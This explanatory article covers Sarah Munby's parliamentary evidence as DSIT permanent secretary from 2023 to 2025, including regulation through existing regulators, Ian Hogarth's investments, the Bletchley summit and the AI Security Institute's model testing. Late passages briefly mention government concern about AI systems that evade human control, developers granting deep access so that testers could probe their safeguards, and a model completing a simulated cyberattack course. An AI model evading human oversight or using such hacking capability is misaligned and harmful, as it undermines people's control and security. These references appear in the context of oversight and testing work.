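# Sarah Munby's evidence to Parliament on UK AI policy, 2023 to 2025

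## Sarah Munby's career and what a permanent secretary's evidence represents

Sarah Munby is a British former civil servant who led the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) as its permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, from its creation on 7 February 2023 until July 2025. DSIT was then responsible for UK policy on artificial intelligence. In her first year it published the AI white paper, which proposed to govern AI through existing regulators, and set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team under the investor Ian Hogarth that assessed the risks of the most advanced AI models. In November 2023 the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests such models. It has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025.

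Select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs or peers that scrutinise government, questioned Munby in public about this work. Two House of Commons committees did most of the questioning. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (the Science Committee) scrutinises DSIT's policy. The Public Accounts Committee examines whether the government spends public money well, usually starting from a report by the National Audit Office, the independent spending watchdog. Both publish transcripts, but it takes care to tell whose opinions her words express, because a permanent secretary speaks mostly for ministers and only on certain matters for herself.

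### Career

Munby's first job was in government, as an assistant economist at the environment department, according to *Sarah Munby*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, where she held a fellowship. She then spent 15 years at the consultancy McKinsey, where she became a partner and head of its strategy and corporate finance practice in the UK and Ireland. She also led much of the firm's work on productivity across the British economy.

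She returned to the civil service in July 2019 as director general for business sectors at the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). A year later, in the first summer of the pandemic, she became its permanent secretary, replacing Alex Chisholm, who had moved to the Cabinet Office. It was a fast rise for someone so new to Whitehall, and she called the experience "a bit crazy" in an interview with Brecknell (2023) for the trade magazine Civil Service World. Her work at BEIS included support for businesses during Covid, the net zero strategy and the response to the energy crisis, so AI was a small part of her background when she took over DSIT.

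*DSIT perm sec to quit civil service* (Dunton, 2025) reported in March 2025 that Munby had decided to leave. She told staff that she would stay for a few months to help close the government's spending review, and that she had served under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state in her five years as a permanent secretary. Emran Mian, then one of DSIT's directors general, succeeded her. Munby has since become a lay member of the University of Manchester's board of governors. *Munby, Sarah* is the advice on that appointment from ACOBA, the committee that vetted the jobs senior officials took after leaving government.

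### How DSIT came together

The reorganisation of February 2023 split BEIS, sending energy to one new department, business and trade to another, and science and research to DSIT. DSIT's digital and technology policy came largely from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Michelle Donelan, DSIT's first secretary of state, who had been at DCMS, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2023) that DCMS had held some of AI policy "but not all of AI", and that responsibility for semiconductors had been split roughly half and half. So before DSIT, no single permanent secretary was in charge of all AI policy.

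The prime minister decides how departments are structured, and Munby's documented part in the change begins after that decision. Her memo to staff on the day of the announcement opened with "Well that was a call I didn't expect". She told Brecknell that she immediately thought about practical questions, such as whom to tell and in what order, and how to assure people that their jobs were safe. She thought the change had "a pretty compelling logic" and had long wanted to work on digital and technology policy, but she was also sad to lose BEIS.

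George Freeman, a science minister when DSIT began, was a backbench member of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee by December 2024. In the committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), he prefaced a question to Munby by saying that he was very conscious of her work "when we were setting up the Department", and added that it had happened "without much notice". The remark was a courtesy and Freeman gave no detail, but it is the nearest thing to an eyewitness account, and it fits Munby's own story of the unexpected call.

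When Munby resigned, Peter Kyle, the Labour secretary of state from July 2024, credited her with having "helped to create and establish DSIT". Kyle took office 17 months after the department was founded in February 2023, so his tribute is better evidence of her later work than of her role in founding it.

These accounts support the claim that Munby built DSIT as an organisation, but none credits her with proposing the department or choosing its boundaries. She brought staff from different departments under one management and recruited more. By December 2023 DSIT had a little over 2,000 people, about 120 of them in teams that worked only on AI. It had also just announced a second headquarters in Salford. The University of Manchester's *Sarah Munby*, a profile of her as a board member, notes that this repeated what she had done at BEIS.

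### Speaking for ministers

Under the British constitution, civil servants are accountable to ministers, who are accountable to Parliament. Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, after the official who wrote an early version in 1980, applies that principle to select committees. Under the rules, officials give evidence on behalf of their ministers and under their directions. They may explain a policy and the reasons for it, but they should avoid debating whether a different policy would be better, and they keep their advice to ministers confidential.

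An exchange in the House of Lords shows how a permanent secretary's position affects her answers. Donelan, the secretary of state, had written to UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, to question an academic's appointment to one of its advisory panels, and had posted the letter on Twitter. The academic took legal action, and the government paid £15,000 to settle without admitting liability. In the Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), the former science minister Lord Drayson asked whether civil servants had known, when they advised on the letter, that Donelan would publish it. Donelan replied that they had, and that policy and legal officials had cleared the approach. When Drayson put the question directly to Munby, she answered that the secretary of state had already dealt with it, and that she would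 not give "an hour-by-hour, day-by-day description" of who had done what.

Her reply confirms the government's account that the clearances took place, but it does not show whether she, or anyone working for her, thought publishing the letter was a good idea. Her evidence on AI is limited in the same way. When she told MPs in December 2023 why existing regulators mostly had the powers they needed, she was setting out the position of Donelan's department, as she would have had to do whether or not she agreed with it.

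Her remarks outside Parliament present the same difficulty. Speaking to Brecknell in June 2023, she described the new framework for regulating AI as quite different from those of other countries, "and we think it's better". Although she offered this praise without a committee pressing her, "we" meant the department that had published the framework three months earlier. A serving permanent secretary could hardly have told a magazine that it was worse, so the comment is weak evidence of what she personally believed.

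### Answering for money

On spending, though, Munby answered to Parliament personally, because the Treasury appoints a department's permanent secretary as its accounting officer, the official responsible for how it spends public money. If an accounting officer judges that a proposal is improper or poor value for money, she must say so and ask the minister for a written instruction, called a ministerial direction, before the spending goes ahead. If the minister gives one, responsibility for the decision passes to the minister. If she approves the spending without a direction, she is putting her own judgement on record.

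Munby invoked her role as accounting officer in December 2024, after the new Labour government decided to move several digital units from the Cabinet Office into DSIT. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Science Committee, asked when the money for them would follow. Munby replied that the formal transfer of budgets would come later, but that for all effective purposes "I am the accounting officer for that spend now". Kyle, who was sitting next to her, could not have given that answer on her behalf. It meant that MPs could hold her responsible if the units wasted money.

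Eight weeks after Munby's evidence, in the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), Cat Little, the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office, told MPs that the two departments were still "about to transition the accounting officer responsibilities". This suggests that formal responsibility had not yet moved when Munby said it had moved in practice. The statements are compatible, because Munby had distinguished practical from formal responsibility.

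An accounting officer who approves spending does not necessarily endorse the decision that led to it. Donelan told the Lords that DSIT's accounting officer had approved the legal expenditure in the Twitter case. That officer was Munby, so she must have considered the settlement a defensible use of public money. Donelan's explanation was that a long legal dispute would have cost a significant sum even if the department had won. Munby's approval of the payment does not show whether she thought the letter itself wise. Similarly, her acceptance of responsibility for an AI budget shows that she thought the spending proper, but not that she would have chosen the policy.

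### The hearings

Munby gave most of her evidence to Parliament about AI or DSIT's general work in five sessions. The first two were on the same morning. The official notice of the meeting, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence session* (2023), lists AI at 9.15 and the rest of the department's business at 10.30. The committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) is the transcript of the earlier session and the source of the staffing figures above.

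| Date | Committee | Witnesses beside her | Subject | Munby's main topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2023, first session | Science Committee (Commons) | Michelle Donelan | Governance of AI | Staffing, regulators, conflicts of interest in the Taskforce |
| 13 December 2023, second session | Science Committee (Commons) | Michelle Donelan | DSIT's general work | Research funding and how to measure its results; AI only in passing |
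| 12 March 2024 | Science and Technology Committee (Lords) | Michelle Donelan | DSIT's first year | Procurement, intellectual property, university finance |
| 3 December 2024 | Science Committee (Commons) | Peter Kyle | DSIT under the Labour government | Transfer of the digital units, research spending |
| 30 January 2025 | Public Accounts Committee (Commons) | Cat Little; David Knott, the government's chief technology officer | Use of AI in government | State of government technology, plans for the digital units |

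The first session was the only one of the five on how to regulate AI, and Munby answered 12 of its 67 numbered questions. Donelan usually replied first and brought her in for figures or process. Asked how many people in the department worked on AI, Donelan said the number was "expanding by the minute" and handed over to Munby. Whether to legislate was a question for Donelan alone. When Greg Clark, then the chair, pressed Donelan on why the government had not brought forward a law that its own white paper had expected, Munby offered a comment about the department's work with regulators, and Clark asked her to save it for later. Munby spoke alone for longest when Rebecca Long Bailey asked about Hogarth's financial interests. She had handled those checks herself and could answer from her own knowledge.

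The division was sharper in the next two hearings. In the Lords, Donelan took the questions about safeguards for the government's own use of AI and about whether DSIT had enough scientifically trained staff. In December 2024 Munby gave substantive answers to seven of 47 questions, and none of those seven was about AI regulation. When Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, asked what the planned AI Bill would contain and how the AI Safety Institute would work with other bodies, Kyle answered every question. He promised to put companies' existing voluntary commitments into law and to give the Institute more independence from ministers. Munby, who sat beside him, added nothing, so it would be unfair to attribute those promises to her.

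Munby appeared without a minister only at the Public Accounts Committee, which gave her room to speak in more detail and more bluntly. She told MPs that a new official review of the government's digital services was "not a good assessment". She was still stating the government's position. The government had just published the review, and its ministers wanted the problems known because they had a plan to fix them.

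Munby was not DSIT's only official witness on AI. On 8 November 2023, a week after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee held an earlier session of *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). It heard from Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, and Mian, then the director general for digital technologies and telecoms. Mian also accompanied Donelan to the Lords in February 2024 for the Communications and Digital Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). Munby attended neither session.

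## Whether existing regulators were enough: her case and the committee's

Under the AI white paper of March 2023, each regulator would deal with AI in its own field. For instance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) would cover systems that used personal data, and the medicines regulator would cover AI that formed part of a medical device. The government chose not to create an AI regulator or pass a general AI law. Donelan told MPs that AI is used in every sector, so a separate regulator would duplicate other regulators' work and take a long time to set up.

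The UK government consulted on three main proposals. It set out five principles for regulators to interpret within their own remits. SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper* (2024), a summary for technology lawyers, lists them as safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government also planned a central function to keep regulators consistent and look for gaps between them. And it expected to give regulators a statutory duty to have "due regard" to the principles.

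Due regard is a fairly light duty. A regulator must genuinely consider the principles when it makes decisions, but may still conclude that something else matters more. The duty would have given regulators no new powers over companies.

By late 2023 DSIT had built part of the central function. In the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Large language models* (2023), the AI minister Viscount Camrose described a team in the department that looked out for emerging risks and advised regulators on building their expertise. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the deputy director for AI regulation, said it included economists, lawyers, AI forecasters and people from the regulators. She did not know its budget, and her colleagues were still setting up the parts that would support regulators and help them share knowledge.

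The duty had made less progress. According to the white paper, it was expected "when parliamentary time allows", but the King's Speech of November 2023, which set out the government's legislative plans for the session, included no AI Bill. Clark raised the duty's absence with Donelan at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December. Donelan answered that every country would have to legislate on AI eventually, but that rushing to do so before the government understood the risks could stifle innovation. She said that a Bill took about a year, while the next models were due within six months, and that a one-clause Bill on the duty alone would be "very peculiar".

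These are reasons for delaying a large AI Bill, but Clark had asked about a small one. Donelan did not explain how innovation would suffer if regulators had to consider principles that the government already wanted them to follow.

### The argument about powers

When Clark turned to gaps in regulation, Munby defended the policy by arguing that British regulation is mostly "outcome-based". Statutes of this kind tell organisations what they must achieve or avoid and leave the method to them, so they cover an organisation that uses AI as well as one that uses paper files. She argued that AI mostly affects the method, so the organisation has the same obligation as before but has to meet it in "a more sophisticated data environment". She concluded that regulators "typically" already had the legal basis they needed, and that guidance was more often what was missing.

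Her example was data protection law, which already contains obligations on fairness and non-discrimination. If a lender replaces its loan officers with a model trained on their past decisions, the model may learn any bias the officers had towards some groups of applicants. The lender must still treat applicants' data fairly, and the ICO can already enforce that duty. But the lender now needs to know which bias tests to run, how often, and how large a difference between groups calls for action. Munby described this as "a question for ICO guidance, not a question about ICO powers".

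The example supports her case well. A regulator can revise guidance without waiting for Parliament, which is an advantage when the technology changes every few months. The ICO also produced guidance on using AI, which Munby described to the Public Accounts Committee in January 2025 as "very extensive".

Even so, her argument does not settle Clark's question, because she was explaining why regulators did not need more powers, and the due-regard duty would not have given them any. A regulator can have every power it needs and still give AI little attention, or interpret fairness differently from another regulator. The duty was a remedy for those problems, so someone could accept everything Munby said and still support it.

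She also did not think that regulators had to coordinate through formal structures. Clark had pointed out that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, to which DSIT had given £2 million, was a self-selecting group, while AI affected many regulators outside it. Munby replied that regulators with an interest in employment or education, for example, were already discussing AI with each other, and that such arrangements "do not necessarily have to be" codified. That may work when regulators can see that they share a problem, but it gives less assurance about problems that none of them has noticed.

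### A developer with no regulator

The argument applies much less well to developers of general-purpose models. Suppose such a developer sells access to the lender, a hospital and a recruitment agency. The financial regulator supervises the lender, and health regulators have some authority over the hospital. Data protection law applies to the developer where it handles personal data. But no sector regulator supervises the developer's decisions about how to test the model for dangerous abilities or whether the model is safe enough to release.

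Munby's first premise, that a statute already prescribes the outcome and a regulator already enforces it, fails here. If Parliament has never required developers to prevent their models from helping someone build a weapon, there is no obligation for guidance to explain, and developers could lawfully ignore any advice a regulator published.

DSIT officials were looking for gaps by asking each regulator about its capabilities and powers. This made it hard to find harms that no regulator was responsible for, because a regulator can usually say whether it has what it needs for its own job but has much less reason to report such harms.

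Munby did qualify her answer with "typically" and "in the main", and Clark had asked her about existing regulators. For the most advanced models, the government relied separately on voluntary agreements and on testing by the AI Safety Institute. Two months later, DSIT came close to conceding the point. Its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, has one section on regulating the use of AI in its context and another on "the case for new responsibilities" for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems.

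### A review that MPs could not read

In its 2023 interim report, Clark's committee had been broadly positive about the white paper's reliance on existing regulators, but it expected gaps and recommended an analysis to find them. Clark now asked whether the government would publish one. Donelan said the department had not done the work "as formally as you are identifying", since AI was changing so fast that an analysis might look totally different a few months later. But Munby called the department's approach "systematic", saying that officials were covering all the regulators and asking each the right questions.

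Clark then took up Munby's word "systematic". He said the lesson of Covid was to prepare for unexpected threats, and that "systematic preparedness" would be a good principle for government since nobody knew exactly where the threat from AI would come from. He asked whether DSIT could share its review, if it was systematic, and keep it updated.

Clark did not have time to make the full case for publishing the assessment. A changing assessment can be dated and updated, as the government's risk registers are. Donelan's own figure of a year for a Bill also supports the committee's case, because a gap that officials discover late will stay open for at least that long. Publication would also let companies, researchers and people with grievances point out what officials had missed.

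Munby replied that the review was continuous and that it might be appropriate to share more at some point. She said a regulator might begin its conversations with DSIT by discussing whether its board had the right expertise. Once it had built up that expertise, it would sometimes tell DSIT that it no longer needed a power it had first thought necessary. The government would of course act, she said, if she could say clearly and robustly "These are exactly the three gaps", but the conversations were mostly not going that way.

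This evidence is useful because Munby's staff were holding the conversations. An organisation could plausibly ask for new powers before it has learned to use the ones it has. But Munby did not name a regulator or a power, so MPs had no way to find out whether the regulator had been right to change its mind or had simply given up on getting a Bill.

The dispute is therefore about whether Parliament can check a review it cannot read. Under Munby's position, MPs must trust that officials would recognise a serious gap and act on it. Some confidentiality is defensible, because regulators may be franker about their weaknesses in private and a published list of gaps could show companies where the law does not reach, although Munby did not give this reason in her reply. It would justify withholding some details, but not a list of which regulators DSIT had reviewed and what it had concluded about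 each.

### What followed

The government moved some way towards Clark's position in its February 2024 response. Travers Smith's *The UK's approach to AI regulation*, a law firm's summary, describes plans to review gaps in regulators' powers and remits, a new "multidisciplinary team" in DSIT to monitor issues that cut across sectors, and an additional £10 million. The government did not introduce the due-regard duty, but according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, it might still do so after reviewing an initial period in which regulators applied the principles voluntarily.

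Ministers also wrote to the main regulators in February to ask how they were putting the white paper into practice, and published the replies on 1 May as the UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024). In these replies the regulators described their own plans, but Clark had asked to see the department's assessment of where the regulators' powers fell short.

His committee returned to the subject in its final report later that month. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that regulators had told the committee they were "well-placed" to deal with AI in their sectors, much as they had told Munby. The committee welcomed the decision to carry out a gap analysis, but noted that the coming general election would delay any new law. It recommended that the next government report to Parliament every quarter on how well the approach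 was working and whether its own criteria for legislating had been met. This was a good answer to Munby's objection, because quarterly reports can cover a process that never finishes. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the committee was also unimpressed by the funding for regulators, which it compared with the UK revenues of leading AI developers.

The incoming Labour government inherited the recommendations. In December Kyle told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he had asked every regulator to assess how AI below the frontier would affect its sector, and that DSIT would help those without the skills to do it. So he kept the white paper's approach for most uses of AI. Gardner, who had asked about monitoring AI after its release, was not satisfied. In healthcare, she said, one regulator oversees a device's development and another oversees the service that uses it, and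 problems can be missed at the handover. Such a gap can exist even when both regulators have adequate powers. Onwurah suggested that Kyle reply in writing.

Later evidence on Munby's central claim is mixed. In early 2026 several regulators told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that their greatest obstacle was a lack of resources, not of statutory powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. That is close to what Munby had said, though an ICO without enough staff cannot do much with its powers. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had told the same inquiry in October 2025 that AI was regulated "only incidentally and not well", with "big gaps" in coverage, as Computer Weekly reported.

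The Joint Committee on Human Rights sided with the critics and wanted an AI Bill and a new regulator. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026 after ten evidence sessions, calls the law "patchy and confused" and points out that no single body coordinates it. The committee found that people often do not know that AI has affected them, which makes even a well-drafted duty of fairness hard to enforce. It also found that developers were too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

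The regulators' evidence and the committee's conclusion are compatible. The regulators were describing their powers within their own remits, where Munby's argument is strongest, while the committee was also considering matters that fell between or outside those remits. Evidence since 2023 suggests that she was largely right about regulators' powers within their remits, but that her argument did not cover these other matters.

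### The promised AI Bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, the case that fitted her argument worst. The King's Speech that July made a similar promise. In December 2024 Kyle told Gardner that putting the companies' voluntary code into law would not change what it required, and that the AI Safety Institute would become an arm's-length body, with objectives set in statute and protection from interference by "any Minister of the day, including me". He did not want a law that tried to name every possible use of AI. He wanted to act because, he said, nobody could go on television and justify leaving such powerful technology to a voluntary code.

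Eight weeks later Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, asked Munby how the government could keep legal frameworks up to date. He was about to lose his quorum and offered her 30 seconds to answer or the chance to write. She mentioned an open consultation on copyright, then referred him to the section on agile policy-making in the white paper "before the election", adding that "it is a real challenge". She did not mention the AI Bill. Her answer was more cautious than her 2023 evidence, but a 30-second answer is weak evidence. It does suggest that the previous government's white paper was still the department's reference point for keeping legal frameworks up to date.

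The Bill was then delayed. Late in 2025 a witness to the human rights inquiry, in evidence published by UK Parliament, reported a rumour that consultation on it would not begin until the new year, and expected its scope to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. In April 2026 *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), repeated the white paper's view that, for nearly all AI, regulation should apply where organisations put a system to use. In a June debate, a peer complained that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but "have hesitated" over AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In a September letter to a Commons committee, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

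Neither half of Kyle's plan had become law by early December 2026. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing from October, Rough (2026) confirms that the government had not introduced the promised legislation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used the power. The Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November, and the letter's web page still describes the Institute as a research organisation within DSIT. That wording may be out of date, because the AI minister had moved to the Cabinet Office by September, but it gives no sign that the Institute had become an arm's-length body.

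Ministers have since turned to a different Bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On 12 October, the government said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would explore using the Bill to protect essential services from AI risks, including systems that evade human control, and would look at the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Smith reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that within days the government had tabled a new clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, the government will go further than Kyle, who had promised not to disturb the level of regulation that companies had accepted voluntarily.

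Munby said in 2023 that the government would act if she could name exactly three gaps. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, require incident reports and halt a deployment. Most of the ten concern what developers do before or at release, so guidance from existing regulators could not close them. The gaps are in the control of frontier AI, so the list does not refute what she said about data protection, but it shows that a committee could publish a usable gap analysis while the technology was still changing.

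Twelve days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles of his own: human control at every level, transparency from developers, independent verification of how they manage risks, and the use of AI for good. He presented them as the start of a conversation ahead of Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Byrne (2026) transcribed the session in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

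## The Taskforce, the AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley summit

The government relied on testing for the most advanced models, where Munby's case for existing regulators was weakest. In June 2023 it appointed Hogarth to chair a new team inside DSIT, with £100 million to spend over two financial years. Ministers first called the team the Foundation Model Taskforce and later the Frontier AI Taskforce.

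Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that September that he was spending the money mainly on researchers. After 11 weeks he had ten people with real experience of frontier AI, and he was competing with companies that offered them ten times as much. Baroness Harding doubted that a team of AI researchers could design good safeguards without experts from other disciplines. Hogarth replied that he was starting with national security, where he thought delay could do the most harm, and would build up other areas alongside it.

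On 8 November, a week after the government announced that the Taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the state needed its own testing body because companies, though they already did a lot of testing, were under commercial pressure to release their models and were "marking their own homework". Mian also said that the science of testing was so new that public money could help to develop it. Clifford added that private companies did not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. Mian said that funding would continue at the same level until the end of the decade, but would not yet call the Institute fully operational.

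On 13 December, Donelan said the Institute had three functions: evaluating models, doing research, and exchanging information with other countries. She said the Taskforce was "now morphing into the institute" and Hogarth was staying on as chair. Its staff had tested some existing models but were still waiting for the next generation.

Munby said that morning that about 120 people worked only on AI. That was just under 6% of the department, but she gave Graham Stringer a range of 5% to 10%, depending on the definition, because other staff, such as the online safety team, also spent a lot of time on AI. The 120 covered all of DSIT's dedicated AI teams, and she gave no separate figure for the Institute.

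Stephen Metcalfe asked about training for the other 94%. Munby said that every civil servant was due to get seven hours of data training that year, and that DSIT also offered apprenticeships up to postgraduate level. But she also wanted people from outside the civil service who were "really close to the cutting edge". Seven hours is about one working day, so DSIT could not have trained its own staff to test frontier models in time and had to recruit people from the industry, some of whom owned stakes in it.

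### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth was the most prominent example. He had invested in several AI companies, and as the unpaid chair he would learn about unreleased models and influence which companies the government worked with.

The Lords were the first to raise the matter of Hogarth's investments. Hogarth told them in September 2023 that he and Munby had gone through every investment he had made and agreed on measures, including sales, that were "reasonably expensive" for him. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, thought DSIT should publish the arrangements, to protect him as much as anyone. Hogarth welcomed that but saw a reason to wait until the sales were finished. Stowell wrote to the department, and Munby replied on 19 October in a letter that UK Parliament published. Munby wrote that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was commercially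 sensitive and she would not make it public. She offered to meet Stowell instead.

Rebecca Long Bailey asked again at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December. Donelan replied that the people who truly understood frontier AI would supposedly fit into one train carriage, and that anyone with the right knowledge was bound to have some conflicts. Munby then described the process.

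The department began by defining the scope of the Taskforce's work. Hogarth agreed to sell all his holdings related to that scope, "at a significant personal cost", at their value on the date of his appointment, so he could not profit from anything he did or learned as chair. Munby said that she had gone through "every single line of his portfolio" with him and was "absolutely satisfied" that the approach was robust. For other members of the Taskforce, the department adapted the process to each person's investments and influence over policy. It had also set up a dedicated team to do these checks without delaying recruitment.

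As a hypothetical example, suppose Hogarth's shares in a company were worth £1 million when he became chair and £1.5 million when he sold them. Under the valuation rule, he would receive £1 million and give up the other £500,000, even if the price rose because of a Taskforce announcement. If the shares instead fell to £600,000 and he still received £1 million, the rule would protect him from a loss and the buyer would overpay by £400,000. If he received £600,000, the rule would only limit his gains.

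Munby did not say which of these she meant. She also did not explain who would buy the shares, who would keep any increase in value, or how anyone would value a private company's shares, which have no daily market price. When she said the sales "will take place", Hogarth had started work six months earlier.

### Whether MPs had to take her word

Long Bailey asked whether DSIT would publish a declaration of interests for the Institute's leaders. Munby said it would not usually go beyond the normal arrangements for civil servants and public appointments. She said it might give further details once the sales were complete, but that running updates could move the market if someone had a large stake in a private company. Long Bailey concluded that MPs would just have to take her word that there was no conflict. Munby replied that this was "ultimately how the conflicts of interest process in Government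 usually works".

Munby's reason for delay was fair. Buyers who know that an investor has to sell can offer less, and other shareholders might suffer too. But that reason no longer applies after a sale, and it never prevented her from explaining how the valuation rule worked. The fact that the practice was usual also does not show that it was good enough here, since Hogarth's team would be testing the products of companies he had invested in. Munby was vouching for an arrangement she had agreed herself. MPs had her personal assurance on the record and could hold it against her if it proved wrong, but they could not check it themselves.

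DSIT later published details, as she had said it might, in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. The document lists four investments within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth had sold his shares in the first three, and in Faculty, another AI company, which the department judged to be out of scope. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share confidential information with his outside interests. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural, but would take no part in its decisions about companies directly within the Institute's scope.

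The disclosure supports most of Munby's account, including the June 2023 valuation. It describes a fixed price, not just a limit on gains, so the rule would apparently have protected Hogarth from a fall in value too. But he did not sell everything in scope, as he kept his shareholding in Stability AI under arrangements that prevent him from gaining personally from it. That may remove the financial conflict just as well, but it differs from what Munby told MPs he had agreed to do.

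DSIT first published the page on 18 October 2024, ten months after Munby's answer and 16 months after Hogarth's appointment. It doesn't include sums, buyers or dates of sale. Earlier publication would have helped the Lords when Hogarth gave evidence to them in September 2023. Stability AI's head of public policy was a witness in the same session, and the two men discussed the benefits and dangers of open models like Stability AI's. Hogarth was even-handed about them, but a list of his holdings would have let peers judge that for themselves.

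A similar dispute arose in September 2026, after Munby had left. Clifford, by then chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, had accepted a job at Anthropic. He resigned from ARIA so that the new job would not become a distraction, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The government had reportedly been willing to let him do both. In its letter to the secretary of state, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (UK Parliament), the Science Committee questioned whether the rules were rigorous enough to catch conflicts of interest before the government approved appointments. As with Hogarth, MPs learned what the department had agreed only afterwards, although Clifford was moving from public office to a company and Hogarth had moved the other way.

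### The summit

Munby gave almost none of the evidence about the Bletchley summit of 1 and 2 November 2023. Clifford and Mian gave MPs the full account a week later, and Donelan answered the questions on 13 December. In the second session that morning, Donelan cited Bletchley to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee as an example of British soft power. Munby did not mention the summit in that session or to the Lords in March 2024.

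The summit's main public statement was the Bletchley declaration, which all 28 countries present signed, including the United States and China. According to Clifford, it was the first shared statement of what frontier AI is and what risks it poses. The risks ranged from helping a terrorist build a biological weapon to more ordinary harms to society. The declaration is not a treaty and created no formal obligations. The countries also commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

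The testing agreement was separate, and fewer countries took part. Nine companies agreed to work with the governments of the G7, Singapore, South Korea and Australia to test their next models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. Seven had already made voluntary commitments to the White House, and the others were the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's X. The organisers did not invite China to this session. Clifford said this was because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers in the West, and because the testing was intrusive enough to require countries with a history of security cooperation.

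He also explained that the government wanted access to test each model in the form the public would get, and was not asking for its weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. If people could use a model only through a chatbot, testing through the chatbot was enough. If customers could fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own data, the testers had to be able to do so too. An open-source model needed testing in full. The companies had also agreed not to use the testers' questions in later versions, because the questions could reveal how to misuse a model.

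Dawn Butler asked Clifford whether the companies' voluntary agreement was binding. He said it was not a law and that the companies could "in theory" walk away from it the next day. In December, Stringer relayed a worry among Harvard academics that the people who ran AI companies had scant regard for democracy. Donelan disagreed and cited the agreement as evidence, saying "the proof is in the pudding". Clark suggested that large companies would say that, and might welcome rules that blocked competitors. The companies had not yet had to hand over a next-generation model, so signing showed only that they were willing to promise to do so.

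### From safety to security

When Kyle changed the Institute's name in February 2025, the government stressed that the Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025), and Hogarth insisted that its focus "from the start has been on security".

The Institute's new name came with a narrower remit than the one officials had described in 2023. Hogarth had told the Lords that year that national security came first, but Clifford had told MPs that the summit's organisers counted bias as a safety risk. The Institute's researchers had demonstrated such bias at the summit, showing that a model gave less ambitious advice when it had cues that the person asking was working class. Munby was still permanent secretary when the name changed, but the last of her main hearings had taken place two weeks earlier, so MPs did not get to ask her about the change.

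### Whether companies gave the access they promised

Donelan told the Science and Technology Committee that by March 2024 the Institute had begun to test models before and after release, but she did not name them. At some point before the renaming, Anthropic revealed that it had given the Institute a model to test before launch. MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called this "a rare move". That could mean that companies seldom shared models, and so were not keeping to the agreement, or that they shared them but seldom said so, which left outsiders no good way to tell whether they were keeping to it.

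Companies made further commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and an MP later asked whether ministers would take up Google's compliance with them. In Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to keep their agreements, and that the Institute was in discussions with the major developers. The Institute could do little more, because it had no legal power to demand a model.

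Some companies went further than they had promised. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with the Institute and its American counterpart to find weaknesses in their safeguards. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, notes that developers gave "deep system access" for this, more than the public form of a model that Clifford had asked for in 2023. In April 2026 the Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. It was the first model to complete the Institute's simulated cyberattack course, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the Institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

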